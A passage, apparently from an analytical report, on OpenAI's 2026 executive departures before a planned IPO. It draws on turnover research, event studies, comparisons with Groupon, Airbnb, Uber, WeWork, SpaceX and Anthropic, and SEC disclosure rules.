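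The method works only if non-compete law affects a startup's success solely through the replacement of founders, which is debatable because the law also affects how easily a startup can hire and keep engineers. Still, the reversal from a negative to a positive result is a good reason not to judge turnover by how companies with high turnover perform. It also suggests that the supply of replacements matters. California, where OpenAI is based, has long refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, so OpenAI can hire a rival's sales chief fairly easily, and rivals can hire OpenAI's executives in the same way.

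Ewens and Marx studied investors replacing founders, whereas at OpenAI a founder appears to have replaced a hired executive. Investors who remove a founder have money at stake and may see weaknesses the founder can't. Brockman has money at stake too, but he was also building his own team, and nobody outside the company had to agree with his judgment. More generally, investors have lost some of their power to remove founders. *CEO Turnover at Dual Class Firms* (2026) describes how a growing number of technology companies, starting with Google in 2004, have gone public with two kinds of shares, one of which gives founders and other insiders extra votes, typically ten per share.

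Losing a manager it wanted to keep can hurt a young company. *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance* (Wang, 2019) examined young British companies near areas where the government had introduced support for local businesses. The policy gave managers better opportunities elsewhere, so some left for reasons that had little to do with how their own company was doing. Their departures significantly hurt the companies, which suggests that young companies struggle to replace senior managers.

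The results of the American and British studies are compatible. A company that removes a leader usually has a successor in mind and believes the change will help, whereas a company that loses one to a better offer has to find a replacement in a hurry. Dresser's exit looks more like a removal, since Rajic was ready to take over. The exits of Voss, who went back to Salesforce, and Lightcap look like losses, although OpenAI had already given most of Lightcap's work to others. A total of thirteen or sixteen departures includes both kinds.

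*Can Successful Founders Hold on to Their Seats after Going Public?* argues that founders without venture capitalists on board lose their posts before an IPO only when the company is doing badly. With venture capitalists involved, founders are more likely to leave when the company is doing either badly or very well, because the investors may also encourage a founder to step down from a thriving company that has outgrown the founder's skills. If that is right, a departure before a venture-backed company's listing is a much weaker sign of trouble than one at a family firm.

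### How share prices react to an exit

Event studies, which need a listed share, start with prices from well before the news to see how the share normally moves with the market. Researchers then subtract that expected movement from what actually happened:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's usual drift and b is its sensitivity to the market. If a share has a drift of zero and a sensitivity of 1.2, it should rise 1.2% on a day when the market rises 1%. If it falls 0.5% instead, the abnormal return is −1.7%. Researchers add up these returns over several days around the announcement, because news can leak early or take time to affect the price, and then average the totals across many companies.

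In *Are CFOs (Chief Financial Officers) Valuable or Powerful?*, Sim (2023) used this method to study changes of finance chief at large US companies in the S&P 500 index. Of the 728 announcements between 2010 and 2019, Sim removed those that coincided with other important news, such as a merger, and a few with missing data, which left 241. The results depended on what the company said about a successor.

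| Successor | Announcements | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| None named | 65 | −1.10% |
| Interim | 51 | −1.84% |
| From inside the company | 84 | No significant reaction |
| From outside | 41 | No significant reaction |

A further analysis that adjusted for company size, performance and other differences found that the market reaction was about one percentage point better when the successor came from inside the company. The dissertation's abstract describes this as a positive market reaction, but the unadjusted averages don't show one.

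OpenAI kept its finance chief, so Sim's results apply to the August exits only by analogy. If investors treat sales chiefs the same way, OpenAI was right to name Rajic when it announced Dresser's exit, and the news should have had little effect on the price. Even the largest average fall in the table would take about $16 billion off OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. The 10% discount Dujmovic gave as an illustration is more than five times as large, though it also covered several departures and doubts about governance.

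Even if OpenAI had been listed in August, its share price probably would not have shown whether the departures worried investors. Suppose its shares typically moved 2% a day for reasons unrelated to the market. Over seven days, these movements would typically add up to about 5.3%. An effect of 1% or 2% would be hidden among them, and only a fall of around 10% would clearly stand out. Averaging across the study's 65 companies reduces this noise to about 0.7%, so researchers can detect effects too small to see in one company.

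Most event studies of departures concern chief executives, and their results differ. *CEO Turnover Announcements and Information Frictions* reviews several of them. Warner, Watts and Wruck found no abnormal return around top management changes at 269 American companies. Huson, Malatesta and Parrino found positive abnormal returns in 1,344 successions, while Dedman and Lin found negative ones in 251 British departures, especially when the company released no other news.

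*CEO Turnover Announcements and Information Frictions* (2019) also proposes an explanation for the disagreement. When a board fires a chief executive, investors get the good news that the company wants someone better and the bad news that the old chief was worse than they had thought. The bad news dominates if they knew little about the company, but if they could already see that the chief was failing, only the good news is new. Data from 750 changes of chief executive between 2004 and 2014 fit this account. Shares reacted worse to a forced exit when fewer analysts followed the company or when outsiders had less information by other measures. Voluntary exits had a negligible effect in either case.

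OpenAI is hard to place on that scale because it is one of the most closely reported companies in the world, but its accounts were still confidential in August. A large backer with access to sales figures might have welcomed a new sales chief, while a member of the public who had seen Dresser praised on stage had more reason to be alarmed. This difference in access to information could help explain why OpenAI's unnamed investors sounded calmer than the press coverage.

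The same paper found that companies were more likely to present a forced exit as voluntary when investors knew little about the company, and that doing so reduced the fall in the share price. The description of Dresser's exit as a "difficult decision" to pursue other opportunities is therefore weak evidence that she chose to leave.

The 2019 study counted a chief executive under 60 as forced out unless the press reported death, poor health or another job as the reason, or later evidence suggested otherwise. Under that rule, Simo's exit would be voluntary. Dresser's and Malone's would count as forced if they were under 60 and didn't soon take comparable jobs, although nobody has reported that OpenAI dismissed Malone. Such a rule can be useful across 750 cases and still misclassify individual exits. The company exechange instead rates departures at the 3,000 largest listed US companies on a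 scale from 0 (almost certainly voluntary) to 10 (openly forced), as its *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* explains. A scale better reflects how little outsiders know about an exit like Malone's.

The closest evidence on sales chiefs comes from a study of marketing chiefs. Vafeas and Vlittis (2009), in *Stock Market Reaction To Chief Marketing Officer Appointment Announcements*, studied 166 companies that appointed a marketing chief between 1999 and 2005. Shares did better when the new chief had held a senior marketing job before and explained the planned strategy on the day of the announcement. They did worse at companies in fast-growing industries. Rajic's experience would therefore count in OpenAI's favor, but its rapid growth would count against it. The study covers appointments, so it doesn't measure what investors thought of the person who left in August.

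### Large companies and irreplaceable people

An executive's death doesn't reveal what that person thought of the company's prospects, so studying deaths helps separate the effect of losing an executive from what investors infer from a decision to leave. In *Key Man Insurance*, Chandy, Davidson and colleagues (1986) examined 127 key executives of listed American companies who died between 1967 and 1981. Overall, the deaths had little effect on share prices. Large companies seem to cope with losing a senior person, or at least investors expect them to. The small average effect could also hide large reactions that cancelled out, if investors regretted losing some executives and welcomed the replacement of others.

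Smaller companies are more vulnerable to losing key employees. In *Key Human Capital*, Israelsen and Yonker (2017) identified companies that depended on a few people by their disclosures of "key man" life insurance, which pays the company if a particular employee dies. These companies tended to be young, small and growing fast, with unusually volatile shares. When key employees left, the most exposed companies lost 8% of their value. OpenAI is also growing fast, but it has thousands of employees, so more people can take over when someone leaves.

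The key employees in that study also differed from most of the people who left OpenAI in August. They were four times as likely as the study's top managers to have a PhD, which supports the earlier point that OpenAI's researchers are harder to replace than its commercial leaders. If the finding carries over, research departures that attract little attention would be a greater concern for investors than a chief revenue officer's exit.

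How long someone has been at the company may also matter. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) used premature deaths to measure how losing different employees affected American startups. When a startup lost someone who had joined in its first year, not counting founders, its revenue and employment were lower for at least ten years. Losing a later arrival caused only a small, temporary decline. Lightcap joined OpenAI in 2018, more than two years after its founding, and Simo, Dresser and Malone joined the staff in 2025, so all four would count as later arrivals. That is mildly reassuring, though a typical startup has few employees and no executive managing a sales force of 1,200.

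Changes in senior management can also make a company harder to value without making it worth less on average. Clayton, Hartzell and Rosenberg (2003) examined 872 changes of chief executive between 1979 and 1995 in *The Impact of CEO Turnover on Equity Volatility*. Share prices became more volatile afterwards, even when the previous chief executive had left voluntarily and the successor came from inside the company. Forced exits increased volatility more. New leaders may change the strategy, and investors need time to learn how capable they are. OpenAI's chief executive stayed, but Brockman took over most of the business and a newcomer took over sales. A cautious buyer may want a lower IPO price because of that uncertainty, even if they don't believe anyone left because the company was in trouble.

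## Companies that lost senior executives around a listing

When judging one company, it matters who took over the departing executive's work and what else investors learned that week. Averages over hundreds of companies leave out such details, but individual cases supply some of them. Groupon, Airbnb and Uber each lost a senior executive before or soon after going public, and WeWork lost its chief executive while its IPO was failing. SpaceX listed in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, in much the same market that OpenAI hoped to enter.

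### Groupon

Groupon, which sold discount vouchers for local businesses, lost two chief operating officers in 2011. Rob Solomon quit in March, officially because he wanted to return to Northern California, according to *Groupon snares Google exec to be its number two* (Primack, 2011). In April the company hired Margo Georgiadis from Google to run its global sales, marketing and operations. She left on September 23, after five months in the job and six weeks before Groupon's shares began trading. The head of public relations also left that year, according to NBC Chicago's *Groupon COO Steps Down, Returns to Google*.

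She was going back to Google as its president for the Americas. *Top Groupon exec jumps back to Google* quotes her calling it "a hard decision to leave as the company is on a terrific path". Dresser used much the same language in 2026. Groupon did not replace her. Her teams began reporting to the chief executive and co-founder, Andrew Mason, according to AP (2011). Mason wrote on the company's blog that the change would not affect operations.

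Groupon also filed an amended prospectus that day, which reported much lower revenue. Oreskovic's *Groupon COO jumps ship after 5 months* explains that the company had been counting everything customers paid for a voucher, and now left out the share it passed on to the restaurant or shop. This reduced revenue for the first half of the year from $1.5 billion to $688 million, according to MediaPost's *Groupon COO Exits For Google* (2011). On a $20 voucher, Groupon had been reporting $20 of revenue and keeping about $9. Some observers had already blamed executive turnover for delays to the IPO, but having to cut reported revenue by more than half is a bigger problem with investors than losing an executive.

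Even so, Groupon priced its shares at $20 in November, above its expected range of $16 to $18, and they closed their first day at $26.11. Over the next year, Groupon's growth slowed, and it revised a quarter's results and admitted to a weakness in its financial controls. A year after the listing, its shares traded at about $4, while the S&P 500 had risen by about 13%.

Georgiadis's departure may not support McCormick's view. She had seen Groupon's figures from the inside and left just before the payoff, and the shares then lost four-fifths of their value. But McCormick's warning applied only to executives who weren't getting equal or better pay elsewhere, and running Google's business in the Americas was an excellent job. She might have taken it even if she thought Groupon was worth $20 a share.

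### Airbnb

Laurence Tosi, Airbnb's chief financial officer, left in February 2018, almost three years before the company listed. He had joined in 2015 from the investment firm Blackstone, where he held the same role. Gallagher (2018) described his departure as sudden, despite recent reports of tension with the chief executive, Brian Chesky. Airbnb said Tosi wanted to devote himself to his investment fund and outside board seats, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *After an executive shuffle, Airbnb says it won't go public in 2018* (2018). Both accounts could be true, since tension with Chesky may have made working on his own fund more attractive.

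In theory, losing Tosi was worse for a future Airbnb IPO than losing a sales chief would have been, because a finance chief prepares the accounts and helps sell the company to new shareholders. A report quoted by Quartz said investors were generally pleased with how Tosi was preparing Airbnb for a possible listing in 2019, and one noted that the company now closed its books on time.

Airbnb had no permanent successor to Tosi ready. Ellie Mertz, who ran financial planning, filled in while a search firm looked for candidates, according to VentureBeat. Airbnb took almost ten months to find Dave Stephenson, an Amazon executive whose appointment Fortune (2018) reported in late November. Chesky promoted his longtime deputy, Belinda Johnson, to chief operating officer on the day Tosi's exit became public. She left that post in March 2020 and joined the board, so Airbnb lost a second top executive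 nine months before its IPO.

VentureBeat wrote that Tosi's exit would certainly delay the listing. Chesky immediately ruled out 2018, but investors had already been talking about 2019, and the further delay into 2020 had other causes, including a pandemic that nearly stopped travel. Airbnb went public in December 2020 at $68 a share, above the expected range. The shares closed at $144.71 on the first day and were still worth more than twice the IPO price a year later. Too much had happened since 2018 to attribute those prices to Tosi's departure. But his case shows that a company that isn't in a hurry to list can lose its finance chief, take most of a year to replace him and still have a very successful IPO.

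### Uber

Uber went public on May 10, 2019, and four weeks later it announced that Barney Harford, the chief operating officer, and Rebecca Messina, the chief marketing officer, were leaving. Messina had been at Uber for about eight months, the same as Dresser at OpenAI.

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, wrote in an email to staff obtained by CNN that he could now be more involved in daily operations and that he and Harford had agreed the chief operating officer role "no longer makes sense" (*Uber's COO and CMO are leaving one month after disappointing IPO*, 2019). There were other possible reasons for the departures. Abril's *Uber CEO Takes More Control by Absorbing the COO's Role* (2019) pointed out that Uber had just published unimpressive quarterly results. Some analysts cited by the International Business Times suspected that Uber had forced both executives out. Uber had also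 internally reviewed remarks by Harford that some employees considered racially insensitive, according to Bloomberg News' *Uber operating, marketing chiefs leaving in leadership shake-up*. It had closed the review the year before and said it had found no evidence of discrimination.

Neither executive got a direct replacement. According to Engadget (2019), the heads of the rides and food delivery businesses began reporting to Khosrowshahi, and Jill Hazelbaker took over a combined marketing, communications and policy department.

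Uber had priced its IPO at $45, near the bottom of its range. Its shares closed at $44.16 on the day of the announcement, then fell 1.5%, or about 66 cents, in after-hours trading. That figure is rough because few people trade after hours, but it gives a price reaction to two top executives leaving at once, which nobody could observe at OpenAI. The fall was close to the average that Sim found when a large company lost its finance chief and named no successor. A year after the IPO, Uber's shares stood at about $33. The market was roughly flat over that year, but lockdowns had just sharply reduced demand for Uber's rides.

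People who bought Uber's shares at $45 could not have taken the departures into account. There is no evidence that Uber held the news back, but any company planning a management shake-up has a reason to wait until it has sold the shares. A prospectus that shows no management changes is therefore only mildly reassuring. Buyers of OpenAI's shares will at least know about Simo, Lightcap, Dresser and Malone before they decide what to pay.

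### WeWork

WeWork's IPO trouble began before its chief executive left, so his exit did not cause it. Commentators often bring up WeWork when a founder-led company runs into trouble before an IPO, and short accounts make the exit sound like the cause.

WeWork leased office buildings, refitted them and rented out the space. In January 2019 its largest backer, SoftBank, invested at a valuation of $47 billion. WeWork published its prospectus on August 14. The prospectus showed heavy losses, 20 votes for each share held by the founder, Adam Neumann, and business deals between him and the company. Within about a month WeWork and its banks were discussing a valuation of less than half the January figure, and in mid-September they postponed the offering. Neumann resigned as chief executive on September 24, saying that the scrutiny of him had become a distraction. Two senior colleagues, Artie Minson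 and Sebastian Gunningham, replaced him jointly. WeWork withdrew the filing on September 30.

Investors had therefore rejected the price before Neumann left. He resigned six days before WeWork formally withdrew the IPO, and the new leaders may have given up on it sooner than he would have, but by then it had little chance of succeeding. WeWork's losses and Neumann's conflicts of interest explain both the failed offering and his resignation. If anything, investors had wanted him to have less influence, and his departure was part of the attempt to address their concerns.

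WeWork did not reach the stock market until October 2021, when it merged with a listed shell company, so it has no IPO price or first year of post-IPO trading to measure. Its shares lost most of their value in the year after the merger.

### SpaceX and Anthropic

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought his AI company, xAI, on February 2, 2026. Musk had founded xAI with eleven other people in 2023, and all eleven had left by the end of March. A few left long before the purchase. Tony Wu announced his exit on February 10, and Jimmy Ba followed within a day, reportedly amid tension over demands for better models (The Next Web, 2026). Ross Nordeen was the last to leave, about 11 weeks before SpaceX listed. Wayt reported in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers also left after the purchase, some by choice and some not.

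Musk's explanation, in a post quoted by Gizmodo, was that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. This resembles the anonymous claim that OpenAI was clearing out weak leaders, but Musk spoke openly and about a company he had led himself.

In February, Nolan wrote in *X-odus* (2026) that the departures might complicate SpaceX's IPO, but they did not do so in any obvious way. Rowe reported in *SpaceX sets $175 billion IPO target* (2026) that SpaceX planned to sell 555.6 million shares at $135. That comes to $75 billion, so the headline is $100 billion too high. CBS News also reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) that SpaceX raised $75 billion in June. SpaceX's shares swung sharply over the next two months, and a full year of trading data will not be available until June 2027.

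Buyers had good reasons to accept the loss of xAI's founders. The February deal valued xAI at $250 billion and the rest of SpaceX at $1 trillion, so the departures mainly affected a fifth of the combined company's value. Musk, who mattered most to investors, was staying. He was chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman, and would control more than 82% of the votes, according to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). SpaceX could also move executives between its businesses. The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out* reported that, after the listing, Musk replaced several data center leaders with executives from the rocket and satellite businesses.

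The people Anthropic is known to have lost were less senior. Cat Wu, who led product work on its coding tool Claude Code, left on October 30, four days after the company published its prospectus and 20 days before its shares began trading. She went straight to OpenAI to run product management for its core products under Thibault Sottiaux, according to 凤凰网's *离职消息公布仅一天，Claude Code前负责人Cat Wu宣布加盟OpenAI* (2026). She was one of three notable people to leave in under two weeks, along with an engineer who worked on agents and the creator of the desktop app, according to 信報財經新聞's *Anthropic Claude Code一姐離職 過檔OpenAI*.

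Anthropic's top leadership looked steadier. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president, and gives them and five other co-founders joint control of a share with 50.1% of the ordinary vote. Ben Mann, whom the company also calls a co-founder, is not in that group. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson said his role had not changed. It also reports that the seven can each name confidential, ranked successors, so the founders had at least planned for their own departures.

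Anthropic changed its general counsel in August, but it promoted a deputy, Elena Leichty, and kept her predecessor, Jeffrey Bleich, at the company in a new diplomatic post (杨, *Anthropic加速IPO筹备*). By July it had also recruited a Microsoft AI president, Meta's former head of data center construction, and co-founders of OpenAI and xAI (Haranas, 2026, *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*).

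Anthropic's listing went well despite the exits three weeks earlier. The company priced its shares at $83, above the expected range, for a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed at just over $97 on the first day, up 17%, even though US share indexes were at seven-month lows.

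Wu's case counts against the argument about forfeited shares. She left Anthropic much closer to an IPO than anyone at OpenAI did. If she had a standard four-year grant dating from the summer of 2024, a little over half of it would have vested, and she would have given up the rest just before the largest IPO in history. Yet her departure hardly suggests that she thought Anthropic was in trouble. She wrote that she respected OpenAI and mentioned its more than one billion users, a plausible attraction for someone who designs products.

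### The cases side by side

| Company | Role lost | Exit relative to first trading day | Who took over | IPO price | Shares a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groupon | Chief operating officer, the second that year | 6 weeks before | The chief executive | $20, above the range | About $4 |
| Airbnb | Chief financial officer | 34 months before | An interim, then an outside hire after almost 10 months | $68, above the range | More than twice the IPO price |
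| Uber | Chief operating officer and chief marketing officer | 4 weeks after | The chief executive and existing managers | $45, near the bottom of the range | About $33 |
| WeWork | Chief executive | No IPO; 6 days before the withdrawal | Two insiders, jointly | None | None |
| SpaceX | All of xAI's co-founders except Musk | Last exit about 11 weeks before | Musk stayed in charge | $135 | Due June 2027 |
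| Anthropic | Product leader for Claude Code | 20 days before | Co-founders stayed in charge | $83, above the range | Due November 2027 |
| OpenAI | Chief revenue officer | 5 to 11 months before, if it lists in the first half of 2027 | An outside hire, named at once | Not set | Unknown |

Groupon, Airbnb and Anthropic all priced above their ranges after losing executives, while Uber priced near the bottom of its range before it announced any exits. In this small group, departures before a listing were not associated with weak pricing. Faster replacement was not associated with better share performance later either, since Airbnb took the longest to fill its vacancy and has the best one-year result.

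### Why famous cases mislead

These cases can't provide a success rate because they aren't a random sample. People remember Groupon and WeWork because they went badly, then look back for warning signs, and an executive's exit is an easy one to point to. When a listing goes well, people forget the same kind of exit. Few people who bought Airbnb's shares in 2020 would have thought of Tosi, and fewer still would have remembered that Johnson had given up her post that spring.

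Executive exits can seem riskier than they are if people mostly remember the ones followed by failure. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 companies go public and 40 of them lose a senior executive beforehand. Of those 40, 8 turn out to be bad investments, as do 12 of the other 60. The failure rate is 20% in both groups, so losing an executive didn't make a bad investment more likely. But if journalists remember all 8 failures that followed an exit and only 2 of the 32 successes, 80% of the companies they remember failed, and losing an executive seems much riskier than it was.

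Hundreds of the companies in Chahine and Zhang's sample changed chief executive before going public, and hardly any of them serve as cautionary tales. This section leaves out most such cases, which makes turnover look riskier than it is. Companies that never reached an IPO are also mostly missing, both here and in that sample, which has the opposite effect. There is no simple way to correct for both omissions.

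Hindsight also changes what an exit seems to mean. If SpaceX's offering had failed, Nolan's February article would now seem prophetic. People's existing opinions of a company can have a similar effect before the outcome is known. Semafor's *More OpenAI executives exit* (2026) called Lightcap's departure part of "a months-long leadership exodus" and noted in the same item that OpenAI was fighting a perception that it had lost ground to Anthropic. Readers who shared that perception would naturally see his exit as more evidence for it.

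### Groupon as the closest match

Of the six, Groupon in 2011 is the most like OpenAI. Each company hired a woman with a strong record at a bigger technology firm to lead sales, and she left within months. Groupon had already lost a chief operating officer that year, and OpenAI had moved its own aside earlier in 2026. Around the time of the sales chiefs' departures, both companies also told investors that revenue was far lower than the figure they had been using. Groupon's figure fell by 54% once it excluded payments to its partners. OpenAI's annualized revenue figure fell by almost 30%, and Deutscher described the new figure as net, so OpenAI may have made the same kind of change.

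The resemblance has limits. Georgiadis left for a better job, whereas Brockman reportedly told Dresser that her time was up. OpenAI had Rajic ready to take over, and he will have had at least four months in the job before any listing, while Groupon went public with the post empty. OpenAI is also far larger. At an annual rate of $50 billion, its revenue over about five days matches Groupon's corrected revenue for half a year. Groupon later collapsed in large part because competitors could copy its product cheaply and many merchants tried it once and dropped it. OpenAI has serious rivals and much heavier losses, but its revenue was still growing quickly in the autumn of 2026.

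Uber is the better comparison for how authority shifted inside OpenAI. Khosrowshahi took over his chief operating officer's job, much as Brockman took over most of Simo's, and at both companies one person ended up overseeing work that several had shared. However, Khosrowshahi was Uber's chief executive, while Brockman reports to OpenAI's.

When Groupon went public, it had lost two chief operating officers in six months and had not hired a third. OpenAI would be much closer to that position if Rajic left before its IPO.

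## What a company must tell investors about its leaders

Outsiders argued about the August exits without knowing how many shares Dresser gave up, whether OpenAI paid her to leave, or how many people it considered senior leaders. If OpenAI went public, it would have to disclose some of these facts, because US securities law requires a company to describe its leaders to potential investors. How much investors learn would depend partly on which of the four departed executives the rules cover.

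### Who counts as an executive officer

The SEC's Regulation S-K lists what a prospectus must contain, and Item 401 covers directors and executive officers. According to Olshan's *Practice Pointers for Better Disclosure of Director and Executive Officer Professional Biographies*, a company must give their names, ages and business experience so that investors can evaluate them. It must also say how long each has served, so Rajic's entry would show that he started in August 2026.

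SEC rules define an executive officer as the president, any vice president in charge of a principal unit or function "such as sales, administration or finance", and anyone else who makes policy for the company. Dresser ran sales, so she fits the definition closely, and Simo fits it too. Lightcap met it as chief operating officer, but his work on special projects after April may not have qualified. Malone reported to a vice president and very probably did not qualify.

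A senior title doesn't necessarily make someone an executive officer. Of the seven founders who control Anthropic, only Dario and Daniela Amodei count as executive officers, according to Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. The filing doesn't report pay for the other five, who include a chief compute officer and a chief science officer. If OpenAI defined its executive officers as narrowly, investors would learn less about its management than they might expect from a list of C-level titles.

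Item 401 also covers "significant employees", as Olshan (2017) noted. The rule's examples are production managers, sales managers and research scientists, so a company going public might have to include its head of data centers. But the item is about people who hold their jobs now. SEC staff have confirmed that annual reports must describe current officers rather than last year's. The management chapter of OpenAI's prospectus could therefore omit the August exits.

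OpenAI's June draft may fill that gap. When a company publishes its prospectus, it must also publish its earlier confidential drafts, and SpaceX's first is now public. Readers will then be able to compare OpenAI's June list of officers with the final one. Dresser was covering for Simo and Lightcap in June, so the draft should show which of the three the company still considered an executive officer.

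### Pay, severance and share sales

Item 402 requires a company to report what it pays its chief executive, its finance chief and at least three other executive officers, according to Davis Polk's *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies*. The SEC calls this group "named executive officers". Smaller companies can disclose less, but OpenAI doesn't qualify because its annual revenue of $50 billion is above the $1.25 billion limit.

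The rule also requires a company to include up to two former executive officers whose pay would have put them among the top three if they had still been in office at the end of the year. A prospectus published in the first half of 2027 would normally report pay for 2026, assuming OpenAI's financial year follows the calendar. Simo, Lightcap and Dresser could all qualify, but the company has to include only two former officers, so the prospectus will probably leave out at least one of them.

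Whether Dresser appears in the pay table depends on when she received her shares. The table counts a share grant in full in the year the company makes it, even if the shares vest over four years. If she received a large grant when she joined in December 2025, it would count towards 2025, and her 2026 total might be too small to include her. Her 2025 pay might then appear only in the June draft.

Gerut reported that Anthropic's filing valued the stock and options it gave the Amodeis in 2025 at about $13 million, but that they would be worth about $330 million if the company were valued at $2 trillion. The lower figure is an accounting value from around the time of the grant. A better test of McCormick's argument about forfeited shares would therefore multiply the number of unvested shares a person lost by a recent price.

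If Dresser appears in the pay table, OpenAI must describe what she received when she left. Companies usually pay severance to people they dismiss, not to people who resign for a better job, so a payment would support The Information's report that Brockman ended her employment. It wouldn't prove the report, because an executive who resigns may also receive money for helping with the handover.

Another rule could reveal whether the departing executives sold shares in the August tender offer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *(Item 404) Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons* requires a company to describe its dealings with insiders, including people who were executive officers for only part of the reporting period. The threshold is usually $120,000. If OpenAI bought shares from Lightcap for more than that, it would probably have to report the purchase, giving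 investors a figure in place of Forlini's guess about Lightcap's gains.

The SEC is trying to shorten executive pay disclosure. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, called Item 402, the rule that governs it, a "Frankenstein monster", according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC nears proposal to scale back executive compensation disclosures*. On May 19, 2026, the agency proposed lighter rules for companies with a public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, of less than $2 billion (Kesner and Weinstein, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes*, 2026). OpenAI's float would almost certainly be far larger. But under the proposal, the companies that get the lighter rules are called non-accelerated filers, and under the current rules newly listed companies start in that category whatever their size. Anthropic identified itself as a non-accelerated filer on its prospectus. Whether a very large,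 newly listed company could use the lighter rules would depend on the final wording.

OpenAI will probably list before the SEC's proposed cuts to executive pay disclosure take effect. Morrison Foerster stressed in *SEC Proposal Would Significantly Reduce Executive Pay Disclosure* that the existing rule, Item 402, remains fully in force until the SEC adopts a final rule. In July the SEC planned to publish a further proposal on executive pay by October, and Meridian expected in *SEC Publishes Updated Regulatory Agenda* (2026) that any final version would apply no earlier than mid-2027.

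### What a listed company would have reported in August

When its chief executive is leaving, a listed company must file a short report, Form 8-K, within four business days. Item 5.02 of the form covers directors, the chief executive, the president, the heads of finance, accounting and operations, and anyone who does a similar job. Posner explains in *Reminder* that it also covers every named executive officer in the company's latest pay disclosure.

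OpenAI had no duty to report executive departures on Form 8-K in August 2026, because submitting a confidential draft registration statement does not make a company subject to that requirement. If OpenAI had already been listed, the four exits would have been treated quite differently under the rule.

| Executive | Would a listed OpenAI have had to file a report? |
|---|---|
| Fidji Simo | Probably, because of her pay or because her job resembled a chief operating officer's |
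| Brad Lightcap | Very probably in April, when he stopped being chief operating officer; perhaps not in August |
| Denise Dresser | Only if her pay made her a named executive officer, or her extra duties made her the operating chief in practice |
| Chris Malone | Almost certainly not |

The form's list of posts does not include chief revenue officer or head of data centers. Whether Dresser's departure required disclosure would therefore have depended partly on the size of her share grant, which is a poor measure of her importance to customers.

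Under SEC guidance, a public company must disclose when a named executive officer leaves the position given in its latest pay filing, even if that person stays at the company. If OpenAI had been public, it would have told investors in April that Lightcap was no longer chief operating officer, four months before the announcement that drew most of the reaction.

An 8-K might have added little to what the public learned about Dresser's departure. If she gave notice on August 13, the deadline would have been August 19, and OpenAI had already announced her exit by then. Companies must report the fact and date of an officer's departure on the form, but not the reason. Audit Analytics' *CEO and CFO Departures* found that companies vary greatly in how much they disclose about departures. A company can also sometimes delay reporting a new officer's appointment, according to WilmerHale's *Keeping Current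 with Form 8-K* (2024). A listed OpenAI could have used the same polite wording about "other opportunities", and investors would have had to guess the rest when valuing its shares.

### How long buyers have to read the prospectus

The 15-day minimum between publication and the roadshow can leave buyers little time to read a prospectus. SpaceX published its filing on May 20, 2026, and the Miami Herald reported that its roadshow would begin 15 days later, on June 4, with trading on June 12. On a similar timetable, OpenAI's buyers would have just over three weeks to read a document that could be several hundred pages long.

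Leaks can give investors more time. Reuters had seen Anthropic's executive pay by October 6, almost three weeks before the company's filing became public, according to *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Confidential review was originally limited to smaller companies. It began with a 2012 law, and SEC staff opened it to companies of any size in 2017, according to Linklaters' *SEC expands confidential submission options for registration statements*. BDO's *New Accommodations for Nonpublic Review of Draft Registration Statements* (2025) says the staff widened it again in March 2025 but kept the 15-day rule. The SEC does not release its letters to the company, or the replies, until at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect, according to BDO. If SEC staff asked OpenAI to say more about its management turnover, people who bought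 in the IPO would not find out until about a month after buying.

The SEC checks whether a company has disclosed enough, not whether the shares are a good investment. The prospectus must also include any important fact needed to keep readers from being misled, even if no numbered item requires it. If OpenAI praised the stability of its sales leadership, for example, it could hardly leave out the changes involving Dresser, Zoph and Voss. Buyers can sue the company, its directors and the banks over a false statement or a misleading omission.

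### What executives may say before an IPO

US law forbids a company to offer its shares to the public until it publicly files its prospectus, and filing a confidential draft doesn't lift that ban. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly enough to include publicity that stirs up interest in the shares, so a company preparing to list has to be careful about interviews.

There are exceptions. Rule 135 lets a company publish a limited notice that it plans an offering. Anthropic used it in June for an announcement that gave neither the number of shares nor the price. Another rule protects ordinary factual information that a company regularly releases to customers and suppliers. Companies may also sound out large institutional investors privately.

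Executives can still promote products, announce departures and hires, and answer factual questions about either. Forecasting profits, suggesting what the company is worth or recommending the shares is riskier. In 2011, just after Groupon filed to go public, its chairman told a reporter that the company would be "wildly profitable". Groupon later amended its prospectus to tell investors not to rely on the remark.

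In the remarks that news outlets reported from his August interview, Brockman discussed staffing, continuity and the July security failure but did not promote the shares. McCormick and Dujmovic were free to speculate about the IPO because they were not selling shares on OpenAI's behalf. OpenAI was more restricted, so a guarded answer from it is weak evidence that it had something to hide. But the rules probably would not have stopped Brockman from supporting his claim that turnover was normal by giving the number of senior leaders and their usual departure rate.

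### Key-person warnings at Anthropic and SpaceX

Item 105 requires a prospectus to describe the main risks of buying the shares and discourages generic warnings. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus are about risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). A warning that the company depends on its leaders is nearly standard, so the useful information is in the details of that warning.

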